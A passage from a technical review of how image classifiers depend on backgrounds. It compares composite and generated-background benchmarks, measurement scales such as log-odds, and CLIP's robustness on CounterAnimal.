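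Li used 100 objects of each kind and 100 background squares of each kind. Every object is centred and scaled so that the longer side of its bounding box is 134 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. Each object appears once on each kind of background, and each background square appears once behind each kind of object. This gives 100 composites for each of the 64 combinations of object kind and background kind, or 6,400 in total.

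Each pairing uses eight of these combinations, so all pairings contain the same 800 cut-outs and 800 backgrounds, matched differently. If a horse's cut-out is missing a leg, that leg is missing in every pairing. A lower score on one pairing can therefore come only from how particular objects and backgrounds go together.

Forty classifiers took part, each from a different family of designs, with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. Half of them chose the hardest pairing:

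| Object | Background | Change from plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | −51.3 points |
| Cat | Grass | −23.9 |
| Truck | Sea | −21.4 |
| Bus | Concrete wall | −16.0 |
| Car | Clouds | −12.1 |
| Horse | Snow | −10.7 |
| Train | Tree | −3.3 |
| Dog | Sky | −0.4 |

Further tests gave similar results to the 6.6-point drop on new photographs, which was measured on the other half of the classifiers against 200 random pairings. On a third set of 1,600 photographs, the drop was 7.1 points. Li also split the forty classifiers in half in 200 ways and repeated the search each time. The drop on new photographs was always between 5.8 and 7.6 points.

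The result is less general than this consistency suggests. Without airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea, the drop shrinks to about 3 points, with a lower bound under 1. The exhaustive search may also have been unnecessary. Li compared accuracy on the new photographs with the average of all 64 combinations. It was 5.3 points lower for the hardest of the 200 random pairings and 6.5 points lower for the hardest of all 40,320, a difference that could be due to chance.

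The scoring may also exaggerate the differences between kinds of object. Li adds up a classifier's probabilities over all the ImageNet classes that belong to a label. "Dog" covers 118 classes, while "airplane", "horse" and "train" cover one each. If a background makes a classifier unsure, the classifier spreads its probability over many classes, which tends to favour "dog". This could make dogs seem immune to backgrounds and airplanes especially sensitive to them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because no background changed accuracy on trains by more than 4 points.

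### Pasting an object back where it was

To measure the effect of pasting itself, Li pasted each of the 800 objects back onto its own background and compared the result with the original picture. The two differ only in the blending at the edges and in one extra crop and resize of the background. Li left a classifier out of the main result for that set of photographs if its number of correct answers changed by more than eight (one percentage point).

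Of the 20 classifiers used to measure the drop, 18 passed on the first set of photographs, 14 on the second and all of them on the third. Whether a classifier passes depends partly on the photographs. CoAtNeXt Nano, for example, lost four correct answers on the first set and gained 16 on the second.

Most of the excluded classifiers, both of those on the first set and four of the six on the second, were excluded because they gave more correct answers after the object was pasted back. Perhaps the pasted edge makes an object stand out more. On the second set, pasting back added an average of about two correct answers in 800 across all twenty classifiers. The exclusions make little difference to the main result, a drop of 6.9 points with all twenty classifiers and 6.6 with the 14 that passed.

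The net change in right answers can be small even when many labels change. On the first set, pasting back turned ten of FBNet-C's right answers wrong and ten of its wrong answers right, for a net change of zero. In all, its label changed on 30 of the 800 objects. PoolFormer-S24 passed the check with a net gain of seven right answers, even though 53 of its labels changed.

Gains and losses that cancel barely affect an average, but they can mislead any method that classifies images one at a time. For example, a rule that counts an image as "requiring" its background whenever a composite turns a right answer wrong would include FBNet-C's ten losses and ignore its ten gains. The gains and losses also might not cancel on a different background.

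More basically, the check can't detect artifacts that appear only when the scene changes. When an object is pasted back into its own scene, the light matches and any rim of the old background blends in.

Li tested one such artifact by altering the edges of the objects. Moving each outline inward by one pixel, which cuts off some of the rim, changed the drop on the new photographs from 6.6 points to 6.8. Blurring the outline softens the edge and lets a faint trace of the old surroundings through. With all twenty classifiers and the average of all 64 combinations as the baseline, blurring changed the drop from 6.5 points to 6.2. Both changes are small enough to be chance, so neither sharp edges nor rims are likely to explain the result.

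Mismatched light and scale are harder to rule out, but the scores for single combinations suggest that they often have little effect on accuracy. Compared with plain grey backgrounds, accuracy on cats fell by only 2 points when they were pasted onto concrete walls from other photographs, but by 24 when they were pasted onto grass. The cat's light and size can be as wrong against the wall as on the grass. However, a cat without a shadow may look odder on a lawn than in front of a wall, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

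A large drop also doesn't always mean that the combination is rare. Buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs, while the sea appears in 2% of its truck photographs. But in an ordinary airport picture, the building is likely to be in the distance. In the composites, it fills the whole frame behind the airplane, which is a much less familiar view.

### ImageNet-E: growing a background around the object

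Another way to avoid pasting artifacts is to generate a background that fits the object. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *ImageNet-E* that ImageNet-9's visible artifacts leave doubt about what it measures. They instead use a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from images. It can create an image by starting from a noisy one and removing the noise in many small steps.

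They start with an ImageNet photograph whose object already has an outline, and add noise to the whole picture. The model then removes the noise in 50 steps, while an added term pushes the background to become plainer or busier. After each step, they put the original object back inside its outline, with noise to match that stage:

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^{o} + (1 - M) \odot x^{b}_{t-1}$$

Here $M$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, $x^{o}$ is the noisy copy of the original picture, $x^{b}_{t-1}$ is the model's latest version of the background, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The object keeps its original appearance because it comes from the original picture at every step. The object is also part of the model's input at each step, so the model can adjust the background to fit it, which isn't possible in an ordinary composite.

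To measure how much the process itself lowers accuracy, Li and colleagues also ran it without steering the background in either direction. These are the drops in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points, for two networks.

| Edit | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added and removed, no intended change | 1.97 | 0.69 |
| Plainer background | 7.30 | 3.75 |
| Busier background | 13.35 | 4.86 |
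| Random background | 13.34 | 6.04 |

Li and colleagues call the loss in accuracy from the process itself negligible. For both networks, it is about a seventh of the drop on busier backgrounds, which is small but not negligible. For ResNet-50 on plainer backgrounds, it is over a quarter of the drop. Like the check that pastes objects back, this control keeps the original scene, so it can't detect artifacts that appear only when the model generates something new.

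Li and colleagues expected objects to be easier to recognise on simple backgrounds than on complicated ones. Plain backgrounds did reduce accuracy less than busy ones, but surprisingly, all 16 models in the main comparison were still less accurate on them than on the original photographs. Clutter therefore can't be the only cause of the drops. Removing the original setting may lower accuracy, or the smoothed pictures may be unlike the images the models were trained on.

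Li and colleagues report the Fréchet inception distance as evidence of realism. It compares two collections of images using statistics that a neural network computes from them, and a lower value means the collections are more alike. The distance from ImageNet was 15.57 for ImageNet-E with random backgrounds and 34.99 for ImageNet-9. But the measure describes whole collections, so it also reflects which classes they contain, and it can't show that any one picture looks realistic.

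ImageNet-E is narrower than ImageNet. Its 4,352 source photographs show only animals, from 373 classes, partly because animals tend to appear in less messy surroundings. The photographs are also easier to classify. ResNet-50 labels 92.69% of them correctly before any editing, compared with under 80% on ImageNet as a whole.

### ObjectCompose: backgrounds from a description

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) generates new backgrounds from text. One network finds the object's outline, a second writes a caption for the photograph, and a diffusion model then repaints everything outside the outline to match a prompt. The prompt can be that caption, the name of the object's class, or a request for a certain colour or texture.

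They tested seven ImageNet-trained networks on 1,000 photographs, and the middle column gives the networks' average drop. For the last column, they masked the object in edited versions of their full set of 5,505 photographs and used seven CLIP models to predict the class. CLIP scored 20.1% on the original backgrounds.

| Background generated from | Drop in accuracy | CLIP's accuracy without the object |
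|---|---|---|
| The class name | 3.01 points | 34.6% |
| The photograph's own caption | 6.63 | 24.6% |
| A colour | 14.34 | 6.3% |
| A texture | 16.16 | 6.0% |

The considerable drop of 6.63 points for the photograph's own caption comes closest to measuring the effect of editing alone, because the new background should match the description of the old one. Details that the caption left out, visible flaws in the generated scene, and changes to the object are more likely to be the main causes than lost context, since the new backgrounds gave CLIP slightly more information about the class than the originals had. The object's pixels may differ a little from the photograph because the final picture comes from a compressed version of the image.

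Backgrounds generated from the class name have a different problem, because a model prompted with "a picture of a dog" may put part of a dog in the background. CLIP's higher score on these backgrounds is consistent with that, and CLIP models were 4.16 points more accurate on the whole pictures than on the original photographs. A small drop in accuracy on such backgrounds therefore doesn't show that a classifier makes no use of the background, since the new one may help it identify the class.

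The outlines also suggest that the editing sometimes changes the object. Malik and colleagues reran their outlining network on the edited pictures and compared the new outlines with the old. The overlap exceeded 80% of the area covered by the two outlines together in only 65% of the pictures generated from a class name, compared with 91% of those with textured backgrounds. Some of the mismatches may be failures of the outlining network, but Malik and colleagues report that small objects can change shape or spread into the scene. They reduce the problem by enlarging the outlines slightly, which leaves a rim of the original background around the object.

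Malik and colleagues showed that an earlier editing method, LANCE, has a more serious version of this fault. LANCE changes a photograph by altering its caption, without holding the object fixed. Accuracy fell by 12.33 points on its edited pictures. When they masked the backgrounds, accuracy was still 12.8 points lower on the edited objects than on the originals, so the changes to the objects alone could account for the whole drop.

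### What happens when models choose the images

Malik and colleagues built *ObjectCompose* from photographs that seven networks usually labelled correctly, rather than from a random sample, and then tested the same networks on the edited versions. The networks' average accuracy before editing was 97.71%, so the edits could correct few errors.

Testing only objects that a classifier originally got right can make pasting appear to reduce accuracy when it has no overall effect. Pasting objects back made ten of FBNet-C's correct answers wrong and ten of its wrong answers right, so its overall accuracy stayed the same. If the test had included only objects that FBNet-C originally got right, it would have counted the ten new errors but none of the corrections.

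Choosing easy photographs can also make the drop smaller, because a network classifies a large, clear object more confidently. When Malik and colleagues applied the ImageNet-E method to their own photographs, busier backgrounds lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by only 3.1 points, compared with the 13.35 points Li and colleagues had measured. The two ResNet-50s may have been trained differently, but a fourfold difference suggests that the choice of photographs can matter more than the editing method.

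*ImageNet-D*, a set of 4,835 generated pictures from 113 classes, selects in the opposite direction. According to Li, it keeps pictures that several "surrogate" models mislabelled, and these were also difficult for models not used in the selection. This makes the test hard, but a score on it doesn't measure how often a new background causes an error.

Suppose a diffusion model generates 10,000 pictures, and one surrogate mislabels 500 of them. The test keeps only those 500, so the surrogate scores 0% on it, although it was right on 95% of the full set. A second model that is equally accurate on the full set, and shares half of the surrogate's errors, scores 50%. Selecting the pictures this way makes both scores much lower than 95% and makes two equally accurate models look very different.

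Selecting the images that classifiers get wrong also collects images that are difficult for any other reason, including badly drawn objects and wrong labels. The risk is greater in ImageNet-D because, as Malik and colleagues point out, the diffusion model generates the object as well as the background. There is no original photograph in which to check whether the same object was recognisable.

A side experiment by Karl Li shows how much of the difficulty can come from particular images. He matched each of the 800 objects with a single background picture, chosen to make the first half of the classifiers fail as often as possible, instead of pairing kinds of objects with kinds of backgrounds. On these composites, accuracy fell by 11.8 points for 14 classifiers from the other half, compared with 6.6 for the hardest pairing of kinds. So images that some classifiers get wrong tend to be hard for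 others too. But when Li applied the same matches, by position, to new photographs of the same kinds, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, while the hardest pairing still lowered it by 6.6.

In an extreme case, Malik and colleagues optimised generated backgrounds to make one model, a ResNet-50, fail. Its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the other six networks scored between 14.0% and 32.1% on the same images. The images were hard for every network, but because they were optimised against the ResNet-50, they would be a poor basis for ranking it against the others.

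### Control and realism compared

| Test | Control over the background | Realism | Other possible causes of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Class of the photograph it comes from | Low: rough edges and tiled patches | Damaged objects, mismatched light and size |
| Composites by Li | Kind of material, with the same objects and backgrounds in every pairing | Fairly low: one fixed object size, no shadows | Mismatched light and perspective |
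| ImageNet-BG | Real scene, texture or plain colour | Fairly low: accurate outlines but no blending | Objects that are hard to recognise when cut out, which human ratings help to exclude |
| ImageNet-E | Plainer, busier or random | Higher: the background adapts to the object | Flaws in the generated scene |
| ObjectCompose | Written description | Higher for natural scenes, low for colours and textures | Altered objects, added clues to the class |
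| ImageNet-D | Generated together with the object | Varies: nothing in the picture is photographed | Badly drawn objects, selection by model failure |
| ObjectNet | Type of room | Full: unedited photographs | Rotation, viewpoint, clutter, object size |

Unedited photographs can also vary the background without deliberately rotating the objects. CounterAnimal, for example, compares photographs of animals in common and uncommon settings. But the two groups show different individual animals, so the comparison loses the main advantage of composites, which show the same object on both backgrounds.

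The tests of edited images still lack a control that moves each object to another photograph of the same kind of scene, such as a cow from one meadow to another. The light, edges and scale would be about as mismatched as in any other composite, but the setting would still suit the object. Pasting an object back into its own scene avoids these mismatches, while Mixed-Same includes them but often changes the kind of scene as well. With the new control, the drop in accuracy from the original photographs would measure the effect of pasting, and any further drop on unrelated scenes would measure the background's influence better than the BG-Gap does.

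## Do more accurate classifiers depend on the background less?

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues concluded that more accurate classifiers depend on the background less. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally lost fewer percentage points when a random background replaced a fitting one. Li found the same pattern in 2026 with many more classifiers. But much of the trend in the 2020 results disappears when they are measured on a different scale, and some networks with nearly equal accuracy differ greatly in their sensitivity to backgrounds.

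### Two trends from 2020

Xiao and colleagues plotted accuracy on each version of ImageNet-9 against accuracy on ImageNet. The fitted lines rose for every version, including those without an object, so better networks were generally better at guessing the class from the background alone. But accuracy rose more slowly on Only-BG-T than on the composites, and the gaps between accuracy on Mixed-Same, Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next narrowed. Xiao and colleagues concluded that better models can get more information from backgrounds but are harder to mislead with them.

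Both can be true because a network can get better at recognising settings and improve even more at recognising objects. Suppose a misleading background adds 1 point to a wrong class's score, and in 20% of pictures the object adds less than 1 point to the right class's score, so the network mislabels those pictures. In a better network, the background adds 1.5 points, but the object adds less than 1.5 points in only 8% of pictures. The second network responds more strongly to the background, but misleading backgrounds cause it to make fewer errors.

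These are the results for the five networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | ImageNet | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 (small) | 67.9% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.2% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| Most accurate network | 80.0% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |

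More accurate networks tend to score higher on backgrounds alone (Only-BG-T), with one clear exception. EfficientNet-B0 is over nine points more accurate than MobileNetV3 on ImageNet but scores lower on Only-BG-T. The evidence is more convincing that accuracy rises more slowly on Only-BG-T than on Mixed-Rand. From the least to the most accurate network, it rises by 4.9 points on Only-BG-T and by 21.5 points on Mixed-Rand.

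The BG-Gap falls from 13.6 to 7.8 points over the same range, but ResNet-50, in the middle, has the smallest gap. Four of the five networks have ImageNet accuracies within three points of each other, so the trend depends heavily on MobileNetV3.

### The trend on other scales

A gap in percentage points depends partly on the starting accuracy. A new background can change a network's prediction only if the network was already fairly close to predicting another label. Strong networks are in that position on fewer pictures than weak ones, so the same influence from the background changes fewer of their predictions.

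One way to allow for this is to use log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so an accuracy of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A change of one percentage point in accuracy changes the log-odds by about 0.04 near 50% and about 0.11 near 90%. The next table gives the BG-Gap on the log-odds scale and two others, calculated for this report from the published accuracies.

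| Network | BG-Gap in points | Gap as a share of Mixed-Same accuracy | Increase in errors | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 (small) | 13.6 | 19.5% | 45% | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 11.9 | 14.9% | 59% | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.0 | 7.3% | 34% | 0.37 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 8.7 | 10.6% | 48% | 0.50 |
| Most accurate network | 7.8 | 9.1% | 53% | 0.52 |

As a share of Mixed-Same accuracy, the gap still falls by about half from the first network to the last. But the random backgrounds increase the most accurate network's errors by 53%, compared with 45% for MobileNetV3. The trend is much weaker in log-odds, which take both right and wrong answers into account. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the gap is −0.76 in percentage points and −0.37 in log-odds. With only five networks, neither correlation is precise, and sampling error alone could explain the difference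 between 0.59 and 0.52.

If random backgrounds lowered the most accurate network's log-odds by 0.59, as they did for MobileNetV3, its accuracy would fall from 85.4% to 76.5%, a gap of 8.9 points. Its actual gap is 7.8 points, compared with 13.6 for MobileNetV3. Its higher starting accuracy therefore accounts for 4.7 points of that 5.8-point difference.

For the five networks trained on IN-9L, the trend disappears when the gaps are measured in log-odds. Their accuracy on the original photographs ranges from 86.7% to 97.6%, and their BG-Gaps shrink from 22.0 percentage points to about 13, but in log-odds the gaps are 1.00, 1.06, 1.06, 1.00 and 1.05.

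Whether percentage points or log-odds are the better scale depends on the question. Percentage points show how many more pictures a classifier will mislabel when the background changes, and by that measure the more accurate networks are more reliable. Log-odds come closer to showing how much a network relies on the background relative to the object, but only if the same reliance on the background changes the log-odds by the same amount at every starting accuracy. These results can't confirm that it does.

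### The unexplained effect of ImageNet training

The two groups of networks also differ on the log-odds scale. Random backgrounds lower the log-odds by 0.37 to 0.62 for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by at least 1.00 for those trained on IN-9L. Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause and tested three possible ways of reducing the gap.

The first was to use finer classes. A network that has to tell a beagle from a collie may learn to rely on the dog, since both breeds appear in similar places. To test this, Xiao and colleagues chose 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine broad classes, 144 in all. They trained networks on the same images with the labels merged to different degrees, from 144 classes down to nine. With 144 classes, the BG-Gap was 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than with nine, and accuracy on ordinary photographs was slightly lower.

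Adding training data affected the BG-Gap even less. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on subsets of these images, the largest 16 times the size of the smallest. Larger subsets improved accuracy on every test set but hardly changed the BG-Gap. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to cause errors, didn't help either.

The experiment on data doesn't fully rule out an effect of dataset size, because its largest training set had roughly 180,000 images, about a seventh as many as ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues suggest that even more images of the nine classes, or images of the other classes, might help, and they call the cause an open question.

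The ImageNet networks' extra labels may be part of the answer, because some of them name settings, such as "seashore" and "coral reef". An ImageNet network may label an image "coral reef" when it shows a fish pasted onto the reef from another fish photo. That would lower accuracy on Mixed-Same and narrow the BG-Gap. The test with 144 classes couldn't detect this, because all 144 labels belonged to the nine broad classes.

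The results for the two versions of Wide ResNet-50 are consistent with this explanation. The version trained on ImageNet has the smaller gap, 8.7 points against 12.6, but it is less accurate on both kinds of composite. It scores 81.7% against 90.6% on fitting backgrounds and 73.0% against 78.0% on random ones. A simple test would be to restrict the ImageNet networks to the 370 labels that belong to the nine classes and measure their gaps again.

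### Forty newer classifiers

Li's test of hard pairings covers a much wider range of models. Li calculated the rank correlation between the classifiers' ImageNet accuracy and their drops on the hardest pairing. A correlation of −1 would mean that every more accurate classifier had a smaller drop. The correlation was −0.91 for 18 classifiers on the first set of photographs and −0.80 for 14 classifiers on new ones.

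On the new photographs, for example, VGG-16, an older network with an ImageNet accuracy of 73.4%, lost 11.5 points. MaxxViT-V2, with 86.6%, lost 2.4.

Here the trend still holds on the log-odds scale. Li lists each classifier's accuracy on the hardest pairing and over all 64 combinations of object and background. After converting these to log-odds, we again calculated rank correlations for this reference, which were −0.96 on the first set and −0.86 on the new one. The accuracies range from 23% to 59%, so no classifier's drop looks small just because its accuracy is near 100%.

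The way Li chose the pairing may still exaggerate the trend. Li used 20 classifiers to choose it, some weak and some strong, and if backgrounds affect the weak ones more, the weak ones have more influence on the choice. Another pairing may be harder for the strong classifiers, and this test would miss it. Choosing a second pairing using only the strongest classifiers would show how much this matters.

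The results from ImageNet-BG are similar but less regular. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt-L, lost the least accuracy, but ViT-L lost more than the slightly less accurate ResNet 152.

### Accuracy or training data?

More accurate classifiers were often also trained on more data. Li therefore took the 20 classifiers that weren't used to choose the pairing and grouped them by the training data listed in their documentation. The table shows each group's average drop, in percentage points, from the average over all 64 combinations.

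| Training data | Classifiers | First photographs | New photographs | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet only | 15 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Additional data | 5 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The five classifiers with additional data lost less on all three sets, and the uncertainty interval for the difference excludes zero each time. But four of the five are also the four most accurate of the 20 classifiers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the additional data from that of accuracy.

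Among classifiers trained without additional data, the more accurate ones still tend to have smaller drops. Nine of the 14 classifiers tested on the new photographs were trained only on standard ImageNet, and the rank correlation between their ImageNet accuracies and their drops is −0.77. FocalNet-B, one of the nine, has the smallest drop of all 14, at 1.8 points.

Training on more data also doesn't guarantee a small drop. XCiT-S24 and ReXNet-R 2.0x both score 82.6% on ImageNet. XCiT-S24 trained only on standard ImageNet and lost 3.2 points on the new photographs, while ReXNet-R trained on a larger collection of ImageNet pictures and lost 7.7. On the hardest pairing, they score almost the same, 47.0% and 47.7%. ReXNet-R loses more because it does better on the other backgrounds, averaging 55.0% over all combinations compared with 49.9% for XCiT-S24.

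A classifier with a larger drop can therefore be the better choice. Of these two, the one with the larger drop is at least as accurate on the hard backgrounds and about five points more accurate on average.

### Adding noise instead of changing the background

All of these results come from composite images. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, instead left each object in its original photograph. They added random noise to the object in one copy and to the background in another, and compared how much accuracy fell. A network that relies mostly on the object should lose much more accuracy when the noise covers the object than when it covers the background.

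For this test they built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as ship, frog and truck. Online workers outlined the objects by hand. They kept each network's existing weights and trained only a new last layer to choose among the ten classes. They then tested each network on about 5,000 photographs with noise added at seven strengths, repeating each test ten times.

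Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), takes account of the limits on accuracy:

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

Here $a_{bg}$ is accuracy with noise in the background, $a_{fg}$ is accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar{a}$ is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest difference possible with that average. Suppose one network scores 90% with a noisy background and 80% with a noisy object. The difference is 10 points, and the largest possible with an average of 85% is 30 points, so its RFS is 10/30, or 0.33. A second network that scores 60% and 50% also has a difference of 10 points, but the largest possible with its average of 55% is 90 points, so its RFS is 0.11. A higher RFS means the network is more sensitive to the object relative to the background.

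By this measure, the type of training mattered even among accurate networks. Moayeri and colleagues compared two families of vision transformers, ViT and DeiT. DeiT was slightly more accurate on clean RIVAL10 photographs at all three sizes tested (99.30% against 98.96% for the small versions), but it had a much lower RFS, meaning it was more sensitive to the background.

ViT was trained on a larger version of ImageNet, while DeiT was trained on only the standard version, with heavily altered copies of the pictures to compensate. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that these alterations made DeiT more sensitive to backgrounds. ViT's larger training set is an equally plausible reason, and would fit the smaller drops that Li found for classifiers trained on additional data.

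Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS. Moayeri and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easily fooled by small, deliberate changes. But it agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that adversarial training leaves the BG-Gap as large as before.

These networks also show that RFS needn't follow accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 99.10% on clean photographs. Adversarial training lowered that to 97.29% with small changes to the training images and to 93.82% with larger ones. Both adversarially trained versions had much lower RFS than ordinary ResNets, but their RFS was similar despite the 3.5-point difference in accuracy.

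Networks trained to match images with altered copies of those images or with captions also tended to have a lower RFS. As the noise became stronger, RFS rose for vision transformers but stayed about the same for ResNets. The result of comparing the two designs can therefore depend on the noise level.

Noise doesn't suggest a wrong class the way a beach behind a cow might, so RFS doesn't measure how easily a background can mislead a network. Heavy noise anywhere in a photograph also makes it unlike the network's training images. Moayeri and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test that replaced the background with plain grey. Adversarially trained ResNets again lost the most accuracy, along with SimCLR, a network trained to match altered copies of the same picture.

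The results also varied greatly by class. For ships and birds, noise in the background often hurt classification more than noise on the object. Maps of the image areas that most influenced the networks highlighted the water behind the ships and the twigs and branches around the birds.

### When accuracies rise together

In many tests, models that are more accurate on ordinary data are also more accurate under new conditions. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". It seems to suggest that more accurate models rely less on misleading cues, or that such cues do little harm.

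Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the tests are often at fault. Using a cue still helps if the new data preserves the link between the cue and the label. For example, cows in a second country may look different, but if they also stand on grass, a model that uses the grass will do well in both countries.

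Using the background lowers accuracy when the background is misleading. For example, a hypothetical model that uses only the object might be right on 80% of pictures, whatever the background. Another that also uses the background might be right on 95% of pictures with a fitting background and 55% of those with a misleading one.

| Pictures with a fitting background | Object only | Object and background |
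|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in the training data | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 80% | 87% |
| 30% | 80% | 67% |

If 80% of the test backgrounds fit, the second model would rank first, as it does on ordinary data. The order changes only when fewer than 62.5% of the backgrounds fit. An earlier workshop paper on the same idea, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the general condition that the new data must reverse the misleading correlation or weaken it enough.

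Salaudeen and colleagues argue that when a test does this, ordinary accuracy should no longer correlate strongly and positively with accuracy under the new conditions. Most of the leading test sets they examined still showed that correlation, so they concluded that these sets are unsuitable for measuring whether a model avoids misleading cues.

For backgrounds, this means that a rising score on a harder test set, such as ObjectNet, doesn't show that reliance is falling.

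The argument is harder to sustain for the composites. Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next weaken or reverse the link between background and class, yet accuracy on both still rises with ImageNet accuracy. In Li's results for the new photographs, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.93 on the hardest pairing, 0.87 over all combinations and 0.66 on the easiest pairing. Li also looked for pairs of classifiers in which one was reliably better over all combinations but clearly worse on the hardest pairing, and found none that met the criterion set in advance.

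One explanation is that these networks differ much more in how well they recognise objects than in how much they use backgrounds. In the invented example, the object-only model loses its lead if it recognises objects poorly enough, even when most backgrounds are misleading. It is also unclear whether Li's hardest pairing reverses the links that the classifiers learned, since it includes airplanes with buildings, which is a fairly common combination. The 0.93 therefore doesn't clearly contradict the argument.

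In either case, backgrounds had some influence despite the high correlation, since accuracy fell when Li changed only the pairing. Differences such as this drop and the BG-Gap are better evidence about reliance than accuracy on a single set of composites, although they still depend on the scale.

An average can also hide cases in which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched several widely used test sets for groups of images on which the usual pattern fails. In some sets, models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on a group containing over half of the images. Because the groups were selected for showing this effect, some of it could be specific to the models used in the search, but Li reports that the effect persisted in models left out of the search.

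The same could be true of particular backgrounds. Li's trend is an average over eight kinds of object. Comparing ImageNet accuracy with the drop separately for each of the 64 combinations would show whether better classifiers have a smaller drop on all of them or a larger drop on a few.

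## Do CLIP and other newer kinds of classifier rely on backgrounds differently?

Most of the networks compared so far learned from ImageNet's labels. CLIP learns from captions, diffusion classifiers reuse image-generation models, and large vision-language models answer questions in words. In the best-known comparison, which uses backgrounds selected using a CLIP model, unusual backgrounds reduce CLIP's accuracy more than that of ImageNet-trained networks. The order largely reverses when the backgrounds are selected using an ImageNet network.

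### How captions could teach backgrounds

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into lists of numbers. It is trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, so that each picture's numbers resemble those of its own caption more than those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a researcher writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a cow", and CLIP outputs the class whose sentence matches best. This training might make CLIP rely less on backgrounds, because a caption like "a cow on the beach" describes the setting separately from the animal, and because web images show cows in more places than ImageNet does. It might also make CLIP rely on backgrounds more, because if nearly every picture captioned "cow" contains grass, matching grass with the word "cow" improves the training score.

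Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the second effect can occur. They analyze a simplified CLIP with linear encoders, trained on images with two features, one for the object and one for the background. If the background feature is strong enough and nearly always agrees with the caption, the trained model makes many errors on images where the object and background disagree. The proof shows that training on captions doesn't guarantee protection, but it doesn't measure how much real CLIP models rely on backgrounds.

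They also tested whether naming the background in the caption helps. They trained existing CLIP models further on nine kinds of object, each of which appeared on its own background colour 80% of the time. The models were no more robust than models trained with ordinary labels, whether the captions named only the object or the colour too.

### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to test real CLIP models, using photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They removed unclear pictures, including those where the animal was small, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each of 45 ImageNet animal classes, they kept photographs with an "easy" background and a "hard" one. For polar bears, the easy background is snow and the hard one is grass. The set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs, all unedited.

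The models choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The last column converts the published accuracies to log-odds to account for different starting accuracies. In the model names, B, L and bigG indicate size, from smallest to largest, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides each image into.

| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
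|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.25 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 0.73 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 0.88 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 0.86 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 0.75 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 0.81 |
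| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 0.62 |

Larger CLIP models lose less accuracy. Among models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. More data made little difference by itself, since ViT-B/16 lost 20.9 points when trained on the 400 million images of LAION-400M. Data quality seems to matter more. ViT-L/14 lost 16.0 points when trained on LAION-2B, but 9.4 with DataComp-1B and 10.2 with DFN-2B, two strictly filtered collections.

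The benefit of filtering is less clear in log-odds. The drop for ViT-B/16 is almost the same with LAION-2B (0.88), DataComp-1B (0.82) and DFN-2B (0.86). Filtering raised accuracy on both groups, so the higher starting accuracy may explain much of the reduction in the percentage-point drop. Wang and colleagues tried another correction, comparing each model's accuracy on the hard group with the accuracy predicted from its score on the easy group, and report that the benefits of both size and quality remain.

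### Which model chose the backgrounds?

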